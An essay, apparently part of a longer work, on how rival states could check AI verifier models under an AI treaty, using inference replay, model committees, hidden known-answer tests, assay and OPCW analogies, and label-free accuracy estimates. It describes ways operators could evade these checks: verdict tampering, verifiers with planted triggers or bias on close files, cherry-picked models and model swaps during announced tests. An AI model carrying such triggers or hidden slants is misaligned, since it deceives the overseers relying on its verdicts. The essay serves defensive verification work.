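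Two problems remain. The first is that the larger model matched on only about 97% of tokens when an honest operator used an older chip than the checker. The 300-token test would flag about one in five of those honest reports, so A would have to raise the threshold, which would make it easier for B to cheat undetected. The second is that the operator could let the declared model write the whole report and then change only the verdict. That would add only one mismatch, and the test needs 12 to flag a report. Investigators should therefore examine the gap at the verdict, though a close file may well produce a near tie there that rounding could flip.

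### Replay without the excuse

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute written with treaties between rival states in mind, found that most of this variation isn't random at all. When the setup stayed the same, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The only truly random differences came from software for some compressed models, in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they happen to finish. An operator who avoids such software needs to record five things:

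- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the compressed form actually used;
- how the operator divided the model among several chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the number of requests processed together at each step.

The record must also include the input, the seed and the temperature, as in DiFR. The checker can then require an exact match and treat a single differing token as a failure. To save storage, the operator can keep only a digest of the model's internal state near the end of the computation. A change to almost anything earlier in the computation would change the digest.

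A would not need to own B's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya checked in the most complicated part of a small language model. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, but left whole models to future work. Cankaya's program doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Most leading models have that design, so for now a strong verifier would probably need to be replayed on the same type of chip.

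Another approach is to make the arithmetic give the same result under all running conditions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical results from 1,000 runs in 2025 by keeping the order of additions the same regardless of the number of simultaneous requests. This reduced speed by about 61%, and other engineers later cut the loss to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026) reports that several widely used programs for running models now offer such modes. Cooper and colleagues extended the idea across chip types, and their software removed every difference in 11 of 12 tests. In the twelfth, the output for one problem out of more than a thousand still differed by a single token. The lost speed would matter little to a treaty body with 320 files a year.

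Replaying only a sample of the verdicts is also unwise because there are so few of them. Cankaya points out that if a share p of records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Sampling therefore works well for a company with millions of records. But if B's operator altered the verdicts on three of B's 80 files, replaying 20 of the 80 at random would miss all three 42% of the time. The treaty body should replay all 960 verdicts from the three verifiers.

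If B refuses to give A the weights that replay requires, B could supply a cryptographic proof instead. *Seal, Then Sample* produced one for a model with 70 billion weights in about 14 hours, and a checker without the weights verified it in 46 seconds. The proof covered a random sample of the computation. At that rate, B could prove 320 verdicts in about half a year on one machine, though long reports would take longer. If both states hold the weights and their replays conflict, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a referee can settle the dispute, provided that one side is honest. The referee compares the two records halfway through, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. About 30 comparisons narrow a billion steps to one, which the referee recomputes.

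### What the result means

A failed replay may have an innocent cause. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served the same open model, two of those that diverged were using an older template and older instructions. Investigators should correct the settings and replay again before they suspect anyone. If the declared model then returns "violation" on the data centre, there is no longer a dissent, and investigators need to find out who or what changed the record.

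A pass shows that the declared model, given this file, these instructions and this seed, returns this verdict. It is convincing only if B deposited digests of the model and the report before the dispute, because otherwise B could present a harmless model for the audit, with new records to match. A security chip that signs a record of the machine's state can help link the verdict to the declared software, but, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes, it does not show that the model would give the same output again.

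Replay also doesn't check whether the recorded input was genuine. If the verifier looked up a satellite image while judging the file, the checker simply reuses the stored image. Replay can't detect defects in the model either, because the model reproduces them each time. A verifier trained on too few repair periods will pass because it makes the same mistake in every replay. A verifier that B trained to favour B's sites on close files, or to respond to a planted trigger, will also pass.

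## Telling a hard case from a systematic difference

If the replay succeeds, B's declared model did clear the disputed data centre. The file may be a close case on which any good verifier could go either way, or B's verifier may consistently judge such files differently from the others. One verdict from each side is not enough to tell which. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use what they remember about people, had the same problem with two AI judges. The judges conflicted on 51% of the pairs of answers written by GPT models and on 28% of the other pairs. One judge was a GPT model and may have favoured its own family, but the judges may also have applied different standards, and the comparison could not separate the two explanations.

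Each state can instead supply a small committee of models. If the file is hard, the models within each committee should disagree with one another. If the models within each committee agree but the two committees give opposing answers, the cause is probably a difference in how the states built them.

### Five models a side

Suppose A and B each submit five models, and every model returns a probability of a violation.

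| File | A's five models | B's five models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Systematic difference | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 |

On the hard case, A's models vote three to two for a violation and B's vote three to two against. Within each committee, 6 of the 10 pairs of models disagree. Of the 25 pairs with one model from each committee, 13 disagree, so models disagree no more often across committees than within them. On the other file, models in the same committee always agree, and all 25 pairs across committees disagree.

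Mutual information gives the same result in bits, because it divides exactly into two parts:

disagreement among all ten = average disagreement within a side + disagreement between the sides.

If q is the average probability over all ten models, and q_A and q_B are the averages for each side, the second part is

H(q) − ½ [H(q_A) + H(q_B)].

| File | Within A | Within B | Between the sides | Share between the sides |
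|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.007 | 4% |
| Systematic difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 98% |

The averages on the hard case are 0.54 for A and 0.44 for B. If each state reported only its committee's majority verdict, the two files would look identical.

An apparent systematic difference can arise by chance. If ten models, grouped by sponsor into two sets of five, split five to five on a file, the five "violation" votes can fall in 252 ways, and 2 of those put them all in one group. If the sponsor made no difference, this would happen on about 0.8% of evenly split files. With 20 such files a year, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 15%. Four "violation" votes in one group and one in the other is much weaker evidence, since a division at least that lopsided occurs by chance about 21% of the time.

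Experiments suggest that disagreement among one developer's models is a sign of a hard case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave five OpenAI models requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values. Three AI judges checked the answers against OpenAI's published rules. The judges faulted all five answers 9.7% of the time on the requests where the models diverged most, and 0.7% of the time where they diverged least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to rules that contradicted each other or allowed several readings.

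### Committees of near-copies

The comparison works only if the models within each committee differ substantially, because five near-copies of one model will agree even on the hard files.

Changing a model's instructions produces little variety in its answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* had four models sort 825 remarks by tutors into categories, imitating either one of two experts or nobody. Each model's answers were similar whichever expert it imitated, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) between 0.68 and 0.90. Different models imitating the same expert agreed less, with a κ between 0.48 and 0.64. Hamidieh and colleagues built their committee from models by different developers partly because noisy copies of one model would be too alike.

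A and B should therefore record how often each committee splits over the year. If A's five models split on 40 of the 320 files and B's on only 5, it means little that B's models agree on the disputed file, because they agree on almost every file.

It is unclear how much a shared developer increases agreement between models. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested six low-cost models from three companies, which judged emotional-support conversations against written rules. With the rules in Korean, agreement (κ) averaged 0.697 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.687 for pairs from different companies. With the rules in English, both averages were 0.745. But *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports much more variation between companies than within them. Han and Kim had only three same-company pairs, so A and B would need to measure the effect for their own committees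 on files that inspectors have settled.

### Small changes to the evidence

If a case is close, a small change in the evidence should change the verdict. The register at the disputed data centre leaves 7.6 million chip-hours unexplained. Investigators can make copies of the file with more or fewer unexplained hours, adjust the power readings to match, and note the number of hours at which each model switches from "compliant" to "violation".

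Suppose A's five models change their answer at points between 6.9 and 8.1 million hours, and B's between 7.2 and 8.4 million. The real figure, 7.6 million, lies inside both ranges, so the file is borderline for both committees. If A's models instead all switch near 4 million and B's near 15 million, both committees are firm at 7.6 million but apply different cut-offs. The diplomats then know that they disagree about the cut-off and can argue over what it should be.

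Investigators can also change things that should not matter, such as the order of the register or the phrasing of a rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this on pairs of answers so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart. GPT-4 gave consistent results in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Newer models are still sensitive to phrasing. Han and Kim wrote each rule in several forms, two of which meant the same thing, such as "the counsellor does X" and "the counsellor does not fail to do X". Across the six models they tested, the verdict changed between equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases. On short constructed conversations with Korean rules, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano.

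A verdict may also flip after rewording because the verifier is a poor reader. In one of Han and Kim's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation in the final turn, but still found that the counsellor had broken a rule against ending that turn without a summary. To check for this, investigators should make the same changes to files with an obvious answer. If the verifier flips on those as often as on the disputed file, its flips suggest that it is unreliable and are only weak evidence that the disputed file is a hard case.

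### Human disagreement as a yardstick

Independent human experts should also disagree on a hard case. Published rates of disagreement show how much to expect from competent people on tasks that need judgement.

| Task | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two chatbot answers, ties left out | 58 people, mostly graduate students | 81–82% |
| The same task, ties included | the same people | 63–67% |
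| Sort tutors' remarks into about thirty categories | two experts, before discussion | 59% |

The first two rows come from the MT-Bench comparisons. The third comes from *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, in which experts initially disagreed on 336 of 825 remarks. Chance alone would give 50% in the first row and 33% in the second.

If pairs of people agree 80% of the time and every comparison is equally difficult, about 89% of people share the majority view on each one. A panel of ten would then split six to four or more evenly only about 2% of the time. So if ten outside experts split six to four over B's data centre, the file is harder than a typical MT-Bench comparison. If nine of them find a violation, the file is probably not hard, and the result from B's committee needs explaining.

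The experts must write down their verdicts before they see those of the verifiers, which could sway them. In the MT-Bench study, the researchers showed people GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Models that imitate experts are a poor substitute for them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* gave two AI agents the experts' original conflicting labels and had them debate until they reached a decision. The agents matched the experts' eventual consensus on only about half of the disputed remarks.

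Committees of models can also agree on cases where people disagree. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why pupils had failed in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another at a κ of 0.76 to 0.78, while two human raters had reached only about 0.59 before settling their differences. Each model's agreement with the settled human answer was 0.52 to 0.60. A file that is easy for every model on both sides may therefore still be one that people would dispute.

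The experts may also divide by nationality. *GRASP* (2023) offers a way to check this by comparing how much a group of human raters agree with each other and how much they differ from other groups. If A's experts all find a violation and B's all find none, the disagreement exists among people too, and probably comes from how each country reads the treaty. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) recommends treating a human answer key as one more set of answers to compare, since the key may also be wrong.

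### How the metal trade handles it

Mines sell *concentrate*, finely ground ore without the waste rock, at a price that depends on the metal it contains. Buyer and seller each have a laboratory and an interest in the result. Esbensen and Vogel (2023), in *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the “assay exchange” paradigm*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The parties divide a sample into three portions, for the seller, the buyer and an *umpire*, an independent laboratory that both accept. The third portion goes into secure storage.
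2. Seller and buyer each measure the metal content, known as an assay, and exchange results simultaneously.
3. If the results differ by no more than an agreed *splitting limit*, their mean determines the price.
4. If they differ by more, the umpire assays the third portion, and the middle of the three results determines the price.
5. The party whose result is further from the umpire's pays the umpire's fee.

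A contract of the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts*, sets a limit of 0.3% for copper. A Thompson Creek contract, also on Law Insider, makes one party's result conclusive if the other fails to exchange its own in time without good reason. Refining contracts of the Stillwater Mining Company, in Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay*, split the umpire's fee equally if the umpire's result is the exact mean of the other two. Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) list three approved umpires. A contract in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* rotates umpires from lot to lot.

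Suppose a seller finds 28.6% copper and the buyer finds 28.4%. The difference is within 0.3 percentage points, so they settle on 28.5%. If the buyer had reported 27.9% and the umpire found 28.5%, the umpire's figure would be the middle of the three, and the buyer, whose figure was further from the umpire's, would pay the fee.

Exaggerating beyond the limit is therefore risky, but a small bias within it is profitable. If both laboratories find 28.5% but the buyer reports 28.2%, the settlement falls to 28.35%. A partisan verifier that favours its sponsor only on close files would exploit the same tolerance.

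### Setting the limit

The limit should reflect how much honest results vary. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, a 2021 presentation, uses a formula that Forrest, Hinds and Theron proposed in 2015:

limit = t × S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

S is the standard deviation of repeated assays of the same material, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of assays the two laboratories run. The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on how often honest laboratories may exceed the limit. If S is 0.1%, each laboratory runs four assays and the parties accept a 5% false alarm rate, then t is 2.45 and the limit is 0.17%.

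Murray complains that parties mostly negotiate the limit almost as a commercial term, often with little regard for what the measurement method can achieve. He gives the example of two gold mines with the same owner and limit. One mine's material contained much more arsenic and lead, which made its repeated assays vary about seven times as much as the other's.

| Material | Agreed limit | Lots sent to the umpire | Calculated limit | Lots the umpire would then see |
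|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in arsenic and lead | 0.10% | 27% | 0.32% | 8% |
| Low in arsenic and lead | 0.10% | 5% | 0.064% | 12% |

The agreed limit was too tight for one mine and too loose for the other. By the same logic, A and B should set separate limits for air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites.

Murray doubts the formula's assumption that both laboratories are unbiased and equally precise. When lots went to the umpire, the refiner's laboratory won 80% of the time for one mine and 86% for the other. He attributes this to the refiner's greater resources and specialisation. Likewise, a state whose verifier usually loses before the umpire may have a weaker model rather than a dishonest one.

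Esbensen and Vogel object that the whole procedure starts from one sample. If that sample does not represent the shipment, both laboratories can agree closely on the wrong figure. Verifiers that all read the same inspection file have the same weakness.

### From assays to verdicts

Much of the procedure would work for a treaty. A and B could submit their verdicts at the same time, keep a sealed copy of the evidence for an umpire, agree on umpires before any dispute and rotate them. The umpire should be a panel of inspectors or outside experts, because a fourth model might share the errors of the first three.

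Verdicts such as "compliant" and "violation" can't be averaged, because nothing lies halfway between them. When each model gives a single verdict, every disagreement is as large as it can be, and an umpire who must choose one of the two answers decides the case.

Committees give the parties a scale for disagreement again, because they can compare the average probability on each side. Suppose the probabilities from models on the same side had a standard deviation of 0.28 on past close files. With five models a side and a 5% false alarm rate, Murray's formula gives a limit of 0.41 on the difference between the averages. The hard case above, with averages of 0.54 and 0.44, has a difference of 0.10, well below the limit. The other file, with averages of 0.90 and 0.10, has a difference of 0.80, far above it, and would go to the umpire.

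This limit is probably too tight. The models within each committee share data and engineers, so even without tampering, the two committees will differ by more than the spread within each one suggests. A better method is to run both committees on files with known answers and measure how far apart their averages usually fall. Even then, a difference within the limit isn't enough to decide the case. Averaging 0.54 and 0.44 gives 0.49, which is a reason to send inspectors for more evidence rather than clear the site.

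A trader's small errors tend to cancel out over many lots, but a false accusation does not offset a missed training run. A state that wanted to hide such a run would willingly pay an umpire's fee. An honest party would also have to pay the fee in about half of ambiguous cases, so A and B might charge it only to a committee that the umpire repeatedly rules against.

### United for honest reasons, or by selection

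When the members of each committee agree among themselves but the two committees disagree, something systematic separates them, which could be an honest difference in how they read the rule. When Zhang and colleagues compared their three AI judges on 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Most of the conflicts came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the outline because it contained no false statements, and another faulted it for leaving out established science. Two committees could disagree in the same way over a register that is accurate but incomplete.

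Language can also make the models disagree. If the treaty has two official languages, A's and B's engineers will probably give their models different texts. In Han and Kim's experiment, models from different companies agreed with each other less when the rules were in Korean than when they were in English. Negated rules, conditions and exceptions, which are common in treaties, raised the odds of disagreement 5.6-fold compared with plain statements. Adding examples helped with negated rules, but agreement was still lower in Korean than in English.

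Investigators can test both explanations by running A's committee with B's instructions and language version, and B's committee with A's. If the verdicts change with the instructions, the states disagree about the rule, which they can negotiate. If each committee's verdicts stay the same, the difference lies in the training or in the choice of models.

That choice lets a sponsor cheat without planting anything. Some of Han and Kim's conversations met a rule's exception only indirectly, so a literal reading and the intended one gave different verdicts. Depending on the model and the language of the rules, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Suppose the treaty excuses unexplained hours during a reported repair, and B's log only hints at one. B could try dozens of honestly trained models and submit the five that read such hints most generously. The five would agree,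 and inspectors who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong.

A could ask to draw the five models at random from a larger pool, but B could filter the pool first. It would help more if A chose the random seeds for B's training runs and B had to submit every resulting model, although B would still control the training data.

A sponsor that knows about the committee test can also fake a hard case. B could include two strict models so that its committee votes three to two for "compliant" on every close file about its own sites. On any single file, the split would look like genuine uncertainty.

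## Finding a faulty verifier

Suppose replay has confirmed that B's declared model cleared the disputed data centre, and B's five models all disagree with A's five. The two states may read the rule differently, or one of the verifiers may be faulty. To find a fault, investigators need to know how often each verifier is wrong and on what kinds of file. They can test each verifier on files whose right verdict they already know, or try to estimate its accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. The first method gives much firmer results, but somebody has to determine the right verdicts first.

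### Test files hidden in the real work

A *known-answer case* is a test file whose correct verdict the testers know but don't give to the verifier. Testers mix these files, unmarked, into the year's 320 real ones so that neither the verifier nor its operator can treat them differently.

A verifier with an error rate of p gets n independent test cases all right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A verifier with a 5% error rate has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of getting through 60 cases without a mistake, and a higher error rate makes this less likely. If the verifier makes no mistakes in 60 cases, A and B can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 5%. With no mistakes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. The limit rises quickly if the verifier makes mistakes.

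| Errors in 60 cases | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |

An error rate of 5% on 320 files a year would mean 16 wrong verdicts, which is a lot for a treaty. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean cases, nearly as many as the real files in a year.

The limit also applies to the average error rate over all the test cases. If 30 of the 60 describe violations and the verifier catches every one, its rate of missed violations could still be as high as 9.5%. If only 12 describe liquid-cooled sites and the verifier judges them all correctly, its error rate on such sites could still be as high as 22%.

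A and B would be wrong to demand a perfect score, though. A very good verifier with a 1% error rate would make at least one mistake in 60 cases about 45% of the time. If they allow one mistake, this verifier passes 88% of the time, while one with a 10% error rate passes 1.4% of the time.

The arithmetic assumes that the test files resemble the real ones. That is hard to arrange, because testers can be sure of the answer mainly in clear cases, and the states will mostly disagree about close ones. A verifier that slants its judgments only in close cases could pass every test, and so could one that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

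### Who writes the test files

If state A writes the test files, it can train its own verifier on the answers. It can also fill the files with oddities it knows will confuse state B's verifier, and B can do the same. Either state may dispute an answer once it sees which verifier got it wrong.

It helps if the right answer to a test file is a physical fact. Engineers at a data centre in a neutral state could run an undeclared training job for a month, or carry out a month of real repairs, and compile a file from the resulting readings. Nobody could then dispute what the site was doing. One neutral state could prepare the files and another could mark the results, so that no single government controls both. Before sending the first file, the state preparing them should give A and B a cryptographic hash of the full list of test files and answers, which would let it prove later that it had not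 altered the list.

### How chemical weapons inspectors test their laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has run such a system for decades among states that distrust one another. It sends samples from inspections and investigations to national laboratories, many of them run by defence ministries. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 approved laboratories in 24 states, including two each in Russia, the United States and China, and one in Iran.

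To keep its approval, a laboratory normally has to take a proficiency test at least once a year and hold three A grades, or two A's and a B, from its last three tests. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its approval. It then receives no more real samples, though it may still do other work. In March 2026 four laboratories were suspended, and the only four on the list with grades below the standard were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

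In a test, each laboratory has to identify the chemicals that the organisers have added to its samples. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes six samples and a 15-day deadline. A laboratory earns an A if it finds every chemical and supplies enough data to prove it, and each lower grade reflects more misses. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not there, a false positive, fails the test, however good the rest of its report is.

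The OPCW published the results of its 50th test in April 2022 (OPCW, 2022) and those of its 58th in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The counts include the laboratories that helped to run each test, and these laboratories got an A for doing that well.

| | 50th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals to find | 6 | 7 |
| A | 11 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| F (false positive) | 3 | 0 |

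In the 50th test, a Polish laboratory correctly identified five of the six chemicals but failed because it also reported two that were not in the samples. In the 58th, a Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got credit for none and received a D, because its data did not support any of them. A and B could likewise give a verifier no credit for a right verdict when its report cites evidence that does not support the verdict.

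The false positive rule makes sense for chemists, whose mistake could lead to an accusation against a state. It would need some care in the AI treaty, because a verifier with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise at least one false alarm over 30 compliant test files 26% of the time, and unlike a laboratory it does not have two weeks to recheck. The rule would also need to be paired with a penalty for missed violations, since a verifier that returned "compliant" on every file would never raise a false alarm. The OPCW has such a penalty, marking laboratories down for every chemical they miss.

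The OPCW has also split the preparation and grading of its tests between laboratories. For the 58th, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. For the 50th, the OPCW's own laboratory prepared the samples and a French one evaluated the results. Participants discuss the preliminary marks with OPCW staff and have two weeks to comment and to say whether they accept them. A laboratory that made any error must then explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test. In the 58th, both Russian laboratories got an A, as did the American one, the British one and Iran's.

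Tests of a verifier should avoid one feature of the OPCW's tests, which is that laboratories know when they are being tested. The laboratories do not know which chemicals the samples contain, but the OPCW (2025) issued a tentative test schedule covering both 2026 and 2027. Armando Alcaraz, who leads this work at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, told Forensic Magazine that his team starts preparing its instruments as the date approaches. An announced test therefore measures a laboratory at its best. The problem is worse for a verifier, because an operator who knew the date could run a better model that week. Leaving the test files unmarked removes this opportunity, and replaying the test verdicts would expose the swap.

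### The control sample in the Salisbury case

The OPCW also puts samples with known contents into real investigations, and in 2018 one of these samples became the subject of a diplomatic quarrel. On 4 March that year, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. McLeish's *The Skripal case* recounts that Britain blamed Russia eight days later and Russia denied it. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected blood and environmental samples and sent them to four approved laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

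On 14 April, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said publicly that the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland had also found traces of BZ, a drug that incapacitates people for days, and its precursors in the samples (quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, 2018). Lavrov said that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he wanted to know why the OPCW had left this finding out of its report.

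The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied four days later. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), he said that a precursor of BZ known as 3Q "was contained in the control sample prepared by the OPCW Lab" as part of its normal quality checks. It had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had correctly reported finding it, and the full report recorded this.

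Russia did not accept the explanation. Viktor Kholstov, a Russian official who attended the meeting, objected that the laboratories did not need testing because they already had OPCW certificates. Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent* reports that he also asked why anyone would add this particular chemical to samples in a criminal case. Kholstov told reporters that the OPCW had confirmed the presence of BZ itself, but Üzümcü's published remarks mention only the precursor, and only in the control. Russia's formal statement that day, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2018), did not mention BZ. In it, Russia rejected any conclusion about the case until Russian experts had access to the victims and the laboratory data.

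Kholstov's first objection is weak, because a control sample checks the current analysis, whereas a certificate shows that a laboratory did well in past tests. But Russia had no way to check Üzümcü's account. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work, and Spiez's contract barred it from commenting. This secrecy protected the laboratories from pressure but also prevented them from settling the dispute.

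A and B can expect the same trouble. Suppose a test file describes an invented violation at one of B's sites, all three verifiers correctly return "violation", and somebody leaks the verdicts. B would say the file was a test, and A's newspapers would not believe it. If both states already held a digest of the test list, the test writers could publish the list and anyone could check that it matched the digest. A government could still reject the result, but it could not plausibly claim that the testers had invented the control after the fact.

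### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Test files are expensive, so it is tempting to look for accuracy in the verdicts that A and B already have. Dawid and Skene, in a 1979 paper titled *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with the same problem in medicine, where several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. Applied to the treaty, their method runs as follows:

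1. For each file, take the share of verifiers that returned "violation" as a first guess at the probability of a violation.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were the answer key, and work out how often each verifier errs on violations and on compliant files.
3. Recalculate the probability for each file, giving more weight to verifiers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

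The result is a set of error rates that makes the observed verdicts as likely as possible, or at least more likely than any similar set would. The method assumes that, given the truth about a file, the verifiers err independently of one another.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues found a more direct route in *Ranking and Combining Multiple Predictors without Labeled Data* (2014). The simplest version supposes that each verifier is equally accurate on violations and on compliant files. If A's verifier has accuracy a and B's has accuracy b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

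agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

and a little rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Call 2a − 1 the verifier's *edge*, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect verifier. The agreement rate of any two verifiers then gives the product of their edges. Three verifiers form three pairs, and dividing the products isolates each edge:

(edge of A)² = (product for A and B) × (product for A and joint) / (product for B and joint).

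Suppose the three verifiers disagree on 32 of the 320 files. A's verifier differs from the other two on 4 of them, the joint team's on 8 and B's on 20. A's and B's verifiers then disagree on 24 files (7.5%), A's and the joint team's on 12, and B's and the joint team's on 28. The corresponding products are 0.85, 0.925 and 0.825. For A's verifier, 0.85 × 0.925 / 0.825 is 0.953. The square root is 0.976, which corresponds to an accuracy of 98.8%, or about 4 errors. The same calculation gives about 8 errors for the joint team's verifier and about 21 for B's.

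The full method allows for verifiers that are better at one kind of file than the other. It codes each verdict as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance of every pair of verifiers, which measures how much their verdicts vary together. If the verifiers are independent, these covariances are also products. Together they form a grid whose pattern is set by a single list of numbers, its leading *eigenvector*. This list ranks the verifiers by accuracy. Researchers call such methods spectral because they use eigenvectors. Parisi and colleagues also use the list to weight the votes, so that better models count for more.

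### Why two verifiers are too few, and three can mislead

With only A's and B's verifiers, only the product of their edges is known, 0.85, and not either edge separately. A's verifier might be perfect and B's wrong on 24 files, or the reverse, or each might be wrong on about 12. All three possibilities fit the product equally well.

In the general case, each verifier has two unknown error rates, one for violations and one for compliant files, and the share of files that are violations is also unknown. With two verifiers, there are five unknowns. Their verdicts on a file can combine in four ways, but the four frequencies must add up to 1, so only three are independent. With three verifiers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough.

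Even when errors are independent, the algebra always leaves two possible evaluations, as Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) point out in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. In the example, the verifiers are either right on 98.8%, 97.4% and 93.5% of files or wrong on those same percentages. Common sense is usually enough to choose between the two, and a handful of files with known answers would be too.

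Shared errors do far more damage. Suppose A's engineers and the joint team's engineers trained their verifiers on the same flawed power readings, and both verifiers are wrong on all 20 files where only B's verifier dissents. Assume for simplicity that the unanimous verdicts are right.

| Verifier | Files on which it dissents alone | Estimated errors | Actual errors if A's and the joint team's share a flaw |
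|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Joint team's | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| B's | 20 | 21 | 0 |

The method ranks the best verifier as the worst, and no one could detect this from the tallies, because they are the same in both situations. The second and third columns also nearly match. When verifiers are mostly accurate and supposedly independent, the method amounts to counting how often each one loses the vote, and B's diplomats could fairly point this out.

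A fourth verifier would help a little, because it would allow a check on whether independence is plausible. Four verifiers supply 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, which leaves six spare for the check, while three verifiers leave none. But the check does not detect mistakes that all four make on the same files. Since language models share many errors, A and B should use these estimates to decide where to send test files, not as evidence against a verifier.

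### Alarms that do not assume independence

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms don't estimate accuracy, but test whether all the verifiers could meet a stated requirement, such as being right on more than half of each kind of case. A program goes through every possible set of counts for the answers in the key and checks whether the verifiers' tallies would let all of them meet the requirement. If no set of counts allows it, at least one verifier falls short, whatever the true answers are and however the verifiers' errors overlap.

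His 25 comparisons from MT-Bench allow 351 possible keys. The benchmark's makers preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. If the key had eight ties, for instance, GPT-4 could not meet a requirement of 50% accuracy on ties, because it declared only three and so would have missed at least five.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that every key fails for any requirement above 46%. The tallies do not support that figure, because the following key lets both graders do much better.

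| Right answer | Cases in the key | Most the makers could have right | Most GPT-4 could have right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| Second is better | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

Both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of every kind of case. Adding the smaller of the two graders' counts for each verdict (4, 10 and 3) gives 17, or 68% of the 25 cases, and no answer key can let both graders beat that on every kind. Because cases come in whole numbers, the actual limit is 67%. The alarm would therefore sound only if the graders were required to be right on more than two-thirds of each kind.

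This bound is weak. By Corrada-Emmanuel's count, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, measured against human experts' votes, yet the bound would not have alerted a buyer who required 60% accuracy on every kind of case.

The bound is even weaker when there are two verdicts and the tallies are similar. If A's verifier reports 30 violations in 320 files and B's reports 10, the smaller tally for each verdict is 10 violations and 290 compliant files, which add up to 300 of the 320. Although A's verifier reports three times as many violations as B's, the alarm goes off only if the treaty requires at least about 94% accuracy on both kinds of file.

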